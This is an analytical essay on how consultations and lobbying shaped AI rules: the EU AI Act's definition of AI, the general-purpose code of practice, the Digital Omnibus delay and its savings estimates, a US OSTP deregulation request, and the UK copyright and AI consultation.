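Logistic regression is a statistical method that a lender can use to estimate an applicant's probability of default from facts such as income and missed payments. Banks have used it for decades. The Act treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so if logistic regression counts as AI, a bank that uses it to score applicants must meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

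In question 2, the Commission noted that logistic regression had "triggered questions" about which software the Act covers. It then asked respondents to give examples of software that does not meet the definition of AI and explain why. It had a legal basis for asking, because the Act's preamble says the definition should exclude "simpler traditional software systems". But the Commission did not ask for examples of simple software that the definition should include.

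AFME answered the question as asked, naming linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees (which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests). It argued that people choose the inputs, that the same inputs always give the same output, that a model's structure stays fixed after training, and that such methods are transparent and easy to understand. In its answer to question 1, it had proposed changing "may" to "does" in the definition's phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness", which would have changed the law instead of clarifying it.

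ECNL objected to the question for excluding some systems in advance on technical grounds. It pointed out that developers can convert a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, into a decision tree that does the same job. If decision trees were exempt, a company could escape the Act by converting its model without changing the risks. ECNL also cited SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, as evidence that simple systems can do harm. ECNL wanted the Commission to presume that the Act covers all algorithmic and predictive systems unless a company shows otherwise in a particular case.

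ECNL makes the better argument about risk, since being refused a loan harms an applicant just as much when the formula is old. AFME's point about transparency has some merit, because an official can check a short formula more easily than a large neural network. Its point about consistent outputs is weaker, because many neural networks also give the same answer to the same input once trained.

Both organisations answered on the last day. CEPS found that many respondents wanted to exclude regression and several warned of loopholes. Those numbers are poor evidence of support for the exclusion, because respondents were answering a question about what to exclude.

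The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines reject part of AFME's case, stating that a system need not adapt after deployment to count as AI. But they exclude systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", and they suggest that long use can be a sign that a system does only "basic data processing".

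In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that the Commission excluded regression from the definition of AI only when it aids optimisation, so a regression that helps decide who gets public benefits is still AI. The council also called it "bizarre" to consider how long people have used a method when deciding whether it counts as AI. The council's reading of the exclusion is plausible, but a bank's lawyers could read the same paragraph as exempting credit scoring.

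Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between the Commission's own departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. Officials wrote in November 2024 that the method had "triggered questions", so somebody must have raised it with them before then. Banks are the obvious candidates, though a financial regulator might have asked the same thing. The Commission did not say who raised it, so it is unclear whether a firm influenced this question.

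### General-purpose and high-risk systems

In the summer of 2024 the Commission had already consulted on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It asked developers, other businesses, rightsholders, academics and civil society about transparency, copyright and the risks of the most capable models. It planned to use the answers to help draft a code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act.

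The Commission ran a targeted consultation on high-risk systems from 6 June to 18 July 2025. It asked how to decide whether a system is high-risk and what duties should follow. It also asked whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and bans, so respondents could propose additions as well as exemptions.

The form for the consultation on high-risk AI was long, but the space for each answer was short. Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025), in *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, describe an "extremely short character limit". Their team at the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, concentrated on education and selected six questions, the last of which was number 51. They later published longer versions of their answers.

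The Commission must review the two lists regularly. According to a Portuguese government summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, the Commission found it too early to assess whether to add bans, partly because nobody had reported a breach of the existing ones. But a lack of reported breaches is weak evidence about whether other bans are needed. The Commission also said that any evaluation of the high-risk rules would depend on guidance it had yet to publish.

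### Discrimination in the code of practice

Euronews reported that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code from September 2024, with some 1,000 participants commenting. Each draft also set the agenda for the next round of comments. Companies had to argue for removing a risk from the compulsory list, and rights groups had to argue for restoring it once it was removed.

The experts' second draft required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, which might occur if many employers relied on one biased model to screen job applicants. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved this risk to a list of other risks for possible consideration. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four risks that remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss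 of control; and harmful manipulation.

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes confidential papers the two companies sent to EU governments. Both used identical wording to argue for making "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, so they had either coordinated their requests or used a common source.

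This is close to the best kind of evidence of influence, because the new draft addressed a specific written objection. But the investigation doesn't date the papers or show that the experts saw them. The papers went to governments, and the experts worked for neither the governments nor the companies.

The experts could argue that discrimination falls outside the Act's definition of a systemic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a much older and weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that the Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of the most advanced models.

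People who had negotiated the Act also disagreed with the experts. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the responsible commissioner that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary was "never the intention" of their agreement. They argued that a model's capabilities determine whether its developer has extra duties, but that the developer must then assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The eight signatories included Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the governments. They knew what they had intended, but a court would give more weight to the text they adopted.

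The experts also faced political pressure. In February 2025, after criticism from Meta and Google, the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". This pressure may have encouraged the experts to shorten the compulsory list, even if nobody asked them to remove discrimination in particular. The US government's letter against the code is a less likely cause, since the press reported it in late April, after the third draft had been published.

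### Separate workshops for developers

Developers had better access to the experts than other participants. The European Commission invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs as the "main addressees" of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. Participants from roughly 350 other organisations could submit questions and vote on them through an app, but could speak in meetings only if they had a speaking slot. Sources told the investigators that the organisers did not circulate minutes of the developers' workshops, despite promising to.

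The Commission had a good reason to consult the companies whose signatures it wanted. But those companies could discuss the details in private, while a group such as the European Writers' Council did not know who else was taking part. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were possible. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers, which was true in terms of numbers.

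The Commission also hired consultants, including CEPS, to help run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. CEPS's corporate members, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year. Euronews reported in June 2025 that the two campaign groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict. The investigation does not identify any comment the consultants distorted.

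Publishers and authors also lobbied over the code. In January 2025, 15 European rightsholder organisations warned the Commission that the draft contradicted copyright law, according to Euronews, and the trade association News Media Europe still had the same objections in March. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the third draft weakened a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets from other companies to one of making "reasonable efforts". But the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" in carrying out the checks, so the change was smaller than that suggests. The new wording was still closer to what developers wanted than to what publishers wanted.

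The Commission received the final code in July 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The experts kept the four named risks but told developers to consider fundamental rights when looking for other risks, so critics regained some of what they had lost.

### Getting hold of the replies

In January 2025 Michael Veale, a legal scholar in London, asked the Commission for every reply to its 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI models (*All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*). He expected no difficulty, since the Commission had told respondents that it might publish their contributions. Officials first required a postal address, then told him that they no longer accepted requests from non-EU citizens outside the EU. They eventually processed the request, and he narrowed it to 15 documents, including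 11 replies from public authorities and any from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE.

The Commission sent Veale documents but left out respondents' attachments to at least eight of them. The Commission had supplied a template for such attachments, so in some cases the attachment may have been the whole reply. Veale appealed in September 2025. Officials extended the deadline to 28 October, missed it, and later sent a message whose contents are not public. They also opened a second file on the same request and missed its deadline of 22 December.

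Another researcher's request in April 2025, *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines* (Lanamäki, 2025), had more success. It covered the replies that academics and "other industry organisations" had sent about the definition of AI and the bans, but not those from companies that had registered as providers or users of AI systems. The website that handled the request marks it as successful.

If the Commission published all the replies, anyone could check whether a phrase in the guidelines first appeared in a company's answer, and whether the calls to exclude regression came mainly from banks. Tallberg and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 2020 because they had each respondent's answers. The Commission said in its 2024 questionnaire on definitions that it might publish all contributions and a summary that did not quote respondents directly. The summary, by CEPS, came out in May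 2025, three months after the guidelines.

However, publishing the replies would not reveal who first asked officials about logistic regression, because that happened before the consultation opened. Finding out would require the Commission's emails and meeting notes from before November 2024.

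## Consultations in Washington and Brussels on which rules to cut

In September 2025, ten days apart, the European Commission and the White House science office (OSTP) asked the public which existing rules hold back AI or are too hard to follow. Both gave people about a month to respond, and neither asked what the rules achieve. OSTP was collecting material for later reforms, whereas the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act five weeks after its consultation closed.

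### Five kinds of barrier

In OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 26 September, officials asked for federal laws, regulations, guidance, forms and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment or adoption of AI. They argued that most existing rules assume a human makes the decision, explains it and takes responsibility for it. They sorted the resulting barriers into five categories:

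- Regulatory mismatch: a rule demands something that doesn't suit AI, such as constant human supervision, but an agency could often meet the rule's purpose by applying it flexibly.
- Structural incompatibility: the law requires a human decision-maker, so somebody would have to rewrite it.
- Lack of clarity: a rule may cover AI, but nobody has explained how to comply.
- Direct hindrance: a rule targets AI itself. OSTP's example was guidance that stops federal employees from using AI on their work computers.
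- Organisational factors: staff lack training, agencies don't know which exemptions they can grant, or people don't accept the technology.

OSTP then asked six questions. The first two were which uses of AI were being held back by federal rules and which rules were responsible, preferably with a legal citation. It also asked which waivers and exemptions agencies were underusing, how to change incompatible laws, what clarification would help, and whether organisational factors mattered.

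A company that sells software for reading X-rays could answer nearly all of this, because it knows which regulation delayed its product and can cite the paragraph. A patient whose tumour the software missed may think the rules are too weak, but a missing rule fits none of the five categories. She could try the fifth and argue that patients would accept AI sooner if the government tested it more strictly. Some civil rights groups had made a similar argument in OSTP's first consultation that year, but OSTP had also invited comments on any relevant topic then, which it did not do in September.

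The request was less hostile to regulation than its questions suggest. OSTP wrote that the country could not realise AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation" and that safeguards help the public trust the technology. It asked how to change incompatible laws "while preserving regulatory objectives", so respondents could object that a change would defeat a law's purpose. But whether a rule hinders AI "unnecessarily" depends on what the rule achieves as well as the burden it imposes, and OSTP asked for evidence only about the burden.

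Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market advocacy group, sent a reply on the last day that fits the form well. The group told OSTP that many regulations date from "long before the emergence of modern AI technologies". A month earlier, OSTP had written that most federal rules predated "the rise of modern AI". If similar wording appears in a future reform, a researcher who compares the reform only with the comments might credit the advocacy group, although the government used it first.

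The White House had decided on this question in July, when it told OSTP in its AI Action Plan to ask "businesses and the public at large" about federal regulations that hinder AI. OSTP had already expressed concern about burdens on business in February, when it invited suggestions for the plan, so that focus seems to have come from the administration. But one of the companies that had sent in suggestions by March may have proposed the consultation.

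### Meetings before the Brussels call

The Commission reached its question after months of consultations and meetings. It was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to amend several digital laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the package, officials first asked about simplification in three public consultations in spring 2025. One of these, on a strategy for spreading the use of AI, opened on 9 April. The three consultations drew 718 replies in total.

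On 1 July Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, held an "implementation dialogue" on data rules. Her 23 guests included representatives of BMW, Lufthansa, Volvo Trucks and the French AI developer Mistral. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also attended. Google, Meta and Microsoft were not on the guest list. The questions for discussion included whether the EU's data rules were "innovation-friendly enough", particularly for developing AI, and which simplification would strengthen competitiveness.

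A consumer organisation at the meeting disputed the premise, citing a European Investment Bank study in which regulation ranked fourth among obstacles for companies, behind a lack of skilled workers and high energy costs.

The Commission holds these dialogues on many subjects. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* puts business at 71.1% of participants across them and civil society at 11.3%. Most people at the 1 July meeting represented businesses, and the Commission wrote that what it heard there "may also influence the questions asked" in a later review of digital law. The US Copyright Office also acknowledged in writing, before its inquiry, that an earlier meeting could influence what it asked the public.

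On 16 September the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, held a "reality check" on the Act. Officials picked ten business participants from the applicants and invited two civil society organisations. The online meeting lasted two and a half hours and covered companies' preparations, the staff and money they needed, and their experience with the rules already in force. A business association representative estimated that compliance costs €100,000 per high-risk project. The Commission's published account includes the companies' costs without naming the companies.

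The Commission says officials also held "a large number of bilateral meetings" during 2025. The reality check took place on the day the public call opened, so it could not have influenced the call's wording, but the July dialogue and the earlier bilateral meetings could have.

### Who replied, and what they wanted

In its 2025 announcement of the call for evidence, *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, the European Commission asked for research and best practices on "how to simplify its legislation". Respondents who doubted that the legislation needed simplifying had to dispute that premise before they could address the question.

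The call closed on 14 October with 512 replies, according to the staff document. Business associations sent 35.9% of them, companies 27.2%, individuals 9.8%, non-governmental organisations 9.4%, trade unions 2.2% and consumer organisations 1.6%. Most of the rest came from universities, public authorities and unclassified senders. Excluding individuals, business accounted for about 70% of replies, compared with 44% in the 2020 White Paper consultation. A question about the burden of complying with rules naturally attracts those who have to comply. The Commission also allowed only four weeks for replies, compared with almost four months in 2020.

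Not all businesses asked for fewer rules. The Commission reports that respondents of every kind wanted targeted changes to the AI Act rather than an overhaul, and that many small firms asked for guidance and practical help more than for new legislation. In a separate panel of 106 small and medium-sized companies, 30% said they had difficulty knowing which rules applied, while 8% cited bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated requirements. However, the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a reply on behalf of start-ups and smaller firms, complained of duplicate documentation and overlapping duties.

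Officials were looking for rules to simplify, but groups that wanted more protection mostly rejected the terms of the call. EDRi's *Consultation response to the European Commission's call for evidence* (2025) described the exercise as deregulation under another name. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), from the civil liberties network Liberties, opposed any delay to the AI Act and asked for robust assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights and enforcement of the duty to report serious incidents.

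### Industry requests in the proposal

The Commission published the package on 19 November. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared it with companies' replies to the call and with other lobbying papers. The table shows five requests that relate to AI. CCIA, Dot Europe and DIGITALEUROPE are trade associations whose members include large American technology companies. KIBV represents German AI companies.

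| Request | Who asked | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the high-risk rules apply | CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE (at least 12 months after standards or other guidance); Meta (a pause of the Act) | A start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that enough guidance exists, with fixed final dates |
| Less registration | DIGITALEUROPE (none at all); Dot Europe (none for systems that qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules) | None for exempt systems |
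| Wider use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Google (for all AI systems and general-purpose models) | Permission for all AI systems and models, with safeguards |
| Use of personal data to train AI without consent | CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE | Permission where a company has a "legitimate interest", with safeguards |
| A lighter duty to train staff in AI | KIBV | No general duty on companies; governments and the Commission would encourage training |

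*What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), by the campaign group The Good Lobby, reports that seven of the eight changes in the comparison align closely with the positions of large technology companies. The eighth may be the change to the rules on automated decisions, such as refusing a loan without human involvement. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl thought insurers' lobbying was mainly responsible for that change.

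Seven out of eight is a high proportion, but the investigators chose which changes to examine. A fuller test would start from the companies' requests and count how many the Commission refused. Meta wanted the whole Act paused and DIGITALEUROPE wanted the register of high-risk systems abolished, but the Commission did neither. CCIA responded to the package by calling for a wider review of EU digital law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections*.

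The request about bias is better evidence because it is more specific. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use data on matters such as ethnicity or health, under strict conditions, to check whether a system discriminates. Google asked the Commission to extend this to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models", and the Commission proposed nearly the same scope. Businesses also wanted the legal test lowered from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and the new article made that change. The match suggests that industry replies influenced the proposal, but other respondents made similar requests, so it does not show that Google's reply was decisive. The change could also help people who suffer discrimination, if developers use the data as intended.

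KIBV (2026) claimed some of the credit, writing that several changes "directly respond to positions the KIBV has advocated for", though an association has reason to tell its members that their fees produced results.

The most useful dated document is a proposed GDPR amendment that Google sent the German government on 16 August 2025, a month before the call opened. It would have let companies refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took "disproportionate effort". Germany then pressed for limits on such requests, and the Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who "abuse" the right to make them. Google's paper came early enough to have influenced the Commission's proposal through the German government, but the Commission used a different test.

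Publishers also got part of what they wanted. Several individuals who replied to the call, and many businesses, wanted to let people set cookie preferences in their browser instead of on every website. Publishers objected that this would give more control to a few technology companies. The Commission proposed the browser setting but exempted media services from it.

### How the savings add up

The Commission estimates that its AI proposal, reproduced in the Estonian Government Office's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (Riigikantselei, 2025), could save about €297 million to €433 million, nearly all of it from two changes.

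The first is ending companies' general duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. The Commission assumed that this duty cost each company up to €1,000 a year beyond the training it would have given anyway. It multiplied this by the roughly 222,750 companies that use AI and got €222.75 million, between half and three quarters of the total. The Commission set the €1,000 by judgement. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply with parts of the Act early, 36% put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms train their staff without being told to.

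The second is the delay to the high-risk rules. Technical standards tell companies in detail how to comply, and these were late. The same survey asked how much more compliance would cost without them:

- 20% of respondents expected an increase of at least 80%.
- 13.33% expected 50 to 80%.
- 26.67% expected 20 to 50%.
- The others gave no figure.

The Commission derived an average increase of 34%. One gets this number by using 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups and zero for everyone who gave no figure:

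0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 ≈ 34

It applied the 34% to its 2021 estimate that the high-risk rules would cost companies €200 million to €600 million a year, which gave a saving of €68 million to €204 million. Companies that gave no estimate were counted as zero, which lowered the average, so the method was cautious in that respect. But the survey had only 44 respondents, and the percentages for this question are possible only if 15 or 30 of them answered it. The estimate for the whole EU is based on 9 or 18 companies' guesses about costs that most of them had not yet paid.

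Companies' own figures are hard to check. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a firm with standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000 to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The business association's figure at the reality check, €100,000, is several times higher. Perhaps the 2021 estimate was too low, or the association included work that a careful developer would do anyway. The Commission acknowledged in the staff document that no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

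### What a register is worth

The Commission's omissions are clearest in the smallest saving it estimated. A developer whose system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses can decide that the system is exempt because it performs only a narrow task, such as sorting job applications into folders. The Act as adopted in 2024 required developers to register such systems in a public database. The Commission estimated that registration took 2.5 hours at €40 an hour and affected at most 1,485 companies, so dropping the requirement would save up to €148,500 a year across the EU.

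The Commission considered the burden unjustified because exempt systems pose no significant risk. Yet each company decides for itself whether its system is exempt, and the database would have let journalists, rights groups and competitors see which companies had done so. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the database was meant to compensate for this self-assessment. If it had exposed even a few companies that wrongly exempted software used to reject job applicants, it might have been worth far more than €148,500. The Commission did not estimate this benefit, so its calculation can't show whether the change was worthwhile.

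Regulators still have good reason to ask companies about burdens. Officials don't know how many hours a firm spends on paperwork unless the firm tells them. Parliament and the governments added the duty to train staff during negotiations, after the Commission's impact assessment, so nobody had estimated its cost before it became law. Public bodies also don't have to ask about everything in each consultation, and the Commission had already asked about the dangers of AI in 2020, as had the US government in 2023.

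The last of these arguments is the weakest. Respondents in 2020 could rate the danger of discrimination, but they couldn't say whether a register or a training requirement reduced it, because neither existed. In 2025 most of the Act had yet to apply, so neither its benefits nor most of its costs could be observed. The Commission still estimated the costs, using surveys and assumptions. It could have made an equally rough estimate of the benefits, for instance by asking national authorities how many people exempt systems affect and how often companies misclassify these systems.

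The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, explaining that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. It also did not expect the changes to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, argues that the changes are substantive and that the savings estimates are one-sided, since other effects could outweigh the savings. The centre's argument is stronger on the register, because officials could have compared keeping it, dropping it and shortening the form.

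### Who chose to ask about burdens

Political leaders had committed the EU to simplification well before the call for evidence. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made competitiveness a priority in her guidelines for 2024 to 2029. Mario Draghi's 2024 report warned that accumulated rules could harm the European economy. The Commission had announced a digital simplification package in its 2025 work programme, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). National leaders called for more simplification in March and June 2025. In October they asked specifically for packages "on digital", and Commission officials reminded governments of this request in a presentation, *Digital Omnibus* (2025). EDRi, which opposed the package, also traced it to von der Leyen's political agenda.

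Industry was campaigning at the same time. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) reports that the group began leading "industry calls for AI Act simplification" in early 2025 and made detailed recommendations that June. The recommendations came three months before the call for evidence, so they may have influenced which parts of the Act officials considered. But they came after the decision to simplify digital law and after the April consultation in which the Commission asked about difficulties with the Act. Companies may also have lobbied for the guidelines and reports of 2024, but showing that would take evidence from that year.

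The delay also had causes that did not depend on lobbying. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, and many governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. These problems alone could have led officials to conclude that August 2026 was too soon. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the delay on a campaign by technology companies and the Trump administration. Virkkunen rejected the suggestion that the Commission was responding to American pressure.

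According to the published record in both capitals, politicians decided to ask about regulatory burdens. Firms' influence is easier to see in Brussels, where their written requests resemble particular articles of the proposal. The comments on OSTP's request could be compared in the same way only with a finished reform.

### The delay becomes law

EU member governments gave final approval to changes to the AI Act on 29 June 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Companies that had asked for more time therefore got a 16-month delay for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a 12-month delay for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

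The Commission has also begun the Digital Fitness Check, the broader review that the July 2025 dialogue was supposed to inform. According to IAPP (2026), it tests digital law against both competitiveness and the protection of fundamental rights, so respondents have more reason to discuss what the rules achieve. The Commission opened the review's consultation on 19 November 2025, the day it published its proposals for changing the law. It received just under 200 replies by the March 2026 deadline and plans to finish the review in early 2027, more than six months after the governments approved the delay.

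## The UK consultation on copyright and AI

British copyright law has no general fair use principle like the one American developers rely on, so a company that copies books or songs in the UK to train a commercial AI model usually needs permission. Two governments have planned to change this. After a consultation in 2021, Conservative ministers initially chose a broad exception for text and data mining, according to *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of material, includes AI training. Rightsholders could not have opted out of the exception. The Conservatives left office without changing the law.

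Labour took over in July 2024 and opened its own ten-week consultation on 17 December. In the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ministers set out four options:

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: require a licence for training in all cases, and stop companies from avoiding this by training abroad.
- Option 2: allow data mining for any purpose without permission, with few or no restrictions.
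- Option 3: allow data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and make developers disclose more about their training material.

Ministers preferred option 3 and called it "the primary object of this consultation". Fifteen months later they gave it up.

### A preference built into the questions

The government said it would judge the options against three objectives: rightsholders should control the use of their work and be able to seek payment, developers should be able to use large volumes of online content "easily", and both should benefit from greater transparency. Options 1 and 2 each fail one of these almost by definition, because option 1 would require developers to license everything and option 2 would not let authors refuse. Only option 3 offers both some control and some ease of access, so the choice of objectives largely settled the comparison in advance.

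In question 1, the government asked whether respondents agreed that option 3 was most likely to achieve these objectives. A novelist who thinks developers have no claim to easy access could truthfully answer yes and still oppose option 3. Question 2 was fairer because it let respondents say which option they preferred and why.

The next nine questions were mostly about whether people supported the exception, how opting out should work, and how to get developers to comply. There was no similar set of questions about option 1. The government did ask about models trained abroad and about narrowing existing exceptions, both of which mattered to supporters of option 1, but it introduced these topics with "If we were to introduce a new exception".

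Question 7 asked about the legal consequences of ignoring an opt-out. An illustrator who opposed the exception could propose heavy damages and so help to design a scheme she did not want, or skip the question and give up her say over the version ministers favoured. Many rightsholders answered anyway and asked for opt-outs to be as broad as possible. The government had said it would use responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach", although it also wrote that it had not settled the details.

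Some positions were hard to express in the consultation. Many rightsholders wanted to keep the existing law and require developers to disclose their training sources, but option 0 changed nothing and the description of option 1 did not mention disclosure. The government later acknowledged in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it had asked no specific question about enforcing current law against unlicensed training. It also left two compromises off its list of options: an exception limited to research, and a levy that developers would pay to creators in return for freedom to train. Respondents could propose these under question 4, which asked opponents of the government's proposed exception for another approach, or under later questions on research and on the purpose of a model. None of the 47 questions asked what to do for artists who lose work to AI.

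### Who met ministers first

On 17 September 2024, three months before the consultation opened, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, held two round tables on AI and copyright. The science and technology department, DSIT, lists twelve organisations at one, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the trade association techUK. Fourteen attended the other, including UK Music, the Publishers Association, the News Media Association, the record labels' association BPI, and unions for actors and journalists.

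Ministers had heard from the creative industries before they published the questions, although Complete Music Update (2025), a music trade publication, carried the complaint that the government had backed an exception "before even consulting the creative industries". Ministers may still have made up their minds before September, and the lists of meetings do not show when they decided.

Creative organisations also had more meetings on AI and copyright specifically. In a written answer of March 2025, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, estimated that officials from DSIT and the culture department had 31 such meetings with the creative industries from July to November 2024, 14 with AI companies and 4 with both. In January and February 2025, while the consultation was open, AI companies had slightly more meetings than the creative industries, 20 against 17, and another 11 included both.

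Technology companies met the government often on technology policy in general. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation by a news site that covers lobbying, counted 161 recorded meetings between the government and the technology industry in the second half of 2024, including 90 between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. At one meeting in July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's AI work. Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had met the sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor. Kyle replied that meeting technology companies was "how you deliver value for the public", according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*.

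None of Kyle's published meeting entries before the launch lists copyright as the subject. But DSIT recorded that in late October he met Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft to discuss investment and the "regulatory environment", which could easily have included copyright. The government does not routinely publish minutes of officials' meetings. After a request for papers from five of Kyle's meetings, DSIT's *Response* (2025) released some material and withheld other material, partly to protect a "safe space" for making policy.

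These records show that both sides had access, but not who proposed the opt-out. The government cited a similar EU exception from 2019 as a precedent, so officials did not need a company to suggest the idea. The leading developers also preferred a different option. OpenAI and Anthropic both argued for option 2, and techUK reported that some of its members considered option 3 the "minimum bar necessary". Yet Conservative and Labour ministers both began by favouring an exception that would help developers. A shared hope of attracting investment could explain this, as could advice from officials who served both governments, or lobbying that continued through the change of government.

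### What 11,520 replies can show

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. About 80 officials read them without using AI. The government published two counts of which option people preferred. The first, in DSIT and DCMS's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), covered only the survey. The second, in March 2026, also included the preferences officials could identify in emails.

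| Option | Online survey only | Survey and emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | "very low" |
| 3: exception with opt-out (preferred) | 3% | 3% |

The difference between options 0 and 1 matters less than it seems, because many supporters of option 1 were content with the existing law and wanted help enforcing it. More than nine in ten respondents rejected a new exception on either count.

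As in the other consultations, respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures do not measure public opinion. More than 3,000 responses also drew on templates that interested groups and individuals had circulated. Even if all of those responses supported option 1, excluding them would leave it with more than 70% of the remainder, so the templates do not account for the result.

### The campaign and the data bill

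Elton John, Paul McCartney, Kate Bush and Annie Lennox were among the musicians who condemned the plan. As the consultation closed in February 2025, Kyle said he was "really open minded" but would not have one side "forcing" him to choose, according to LBC's *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side*. A chair told a House of Commons hearing that Google and OpenAI had declined to appear because the consultation was still open, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

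The opponents' best opportunity came from a bill on another subject, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government was taking through Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, tried to amend it to add copyright and transparency duties for AI companies, but ministers resisted. Both houses have to agree on a bill's text, and *AI and Copyright*, an account by the law firm Wiggin, describes "drawn-out parliamentary ‘ping-pong’" as the bill went back and forth between them.

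Kidron's side did not win the duties it wanted. Under the compromise, the government had to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. Parliament required the report to consider models developed abroad and to make proposals on subjects including disclosure, licensing and enforcement, possibly by a regulator. The government therefore had to address enforcement of the existing rules, which ministers had left out of their consultation questions.

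Ministers also changed how they consulted. In July 2025 they held a round table with both industries. The UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) lists OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the attendees, along with Sony Music, UK Music and the Publishers Association. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September. By December the government had set up four expert groups, including one on "wider support for creatives", a subject close to the loss of work that the questionnaire had ignored.

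### The March 2026 report

In March 2026 the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and developments abroad. It also decided not to pursue option 2 for the time being, and it rejected the part of option 1 that would have applied British copyright law to models trained elsewhere, because companies might withdraw their products from the UK. Fairhurst (2026) wrote in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, an article for a copyright blog, that the government had "essentially binned all of its options".

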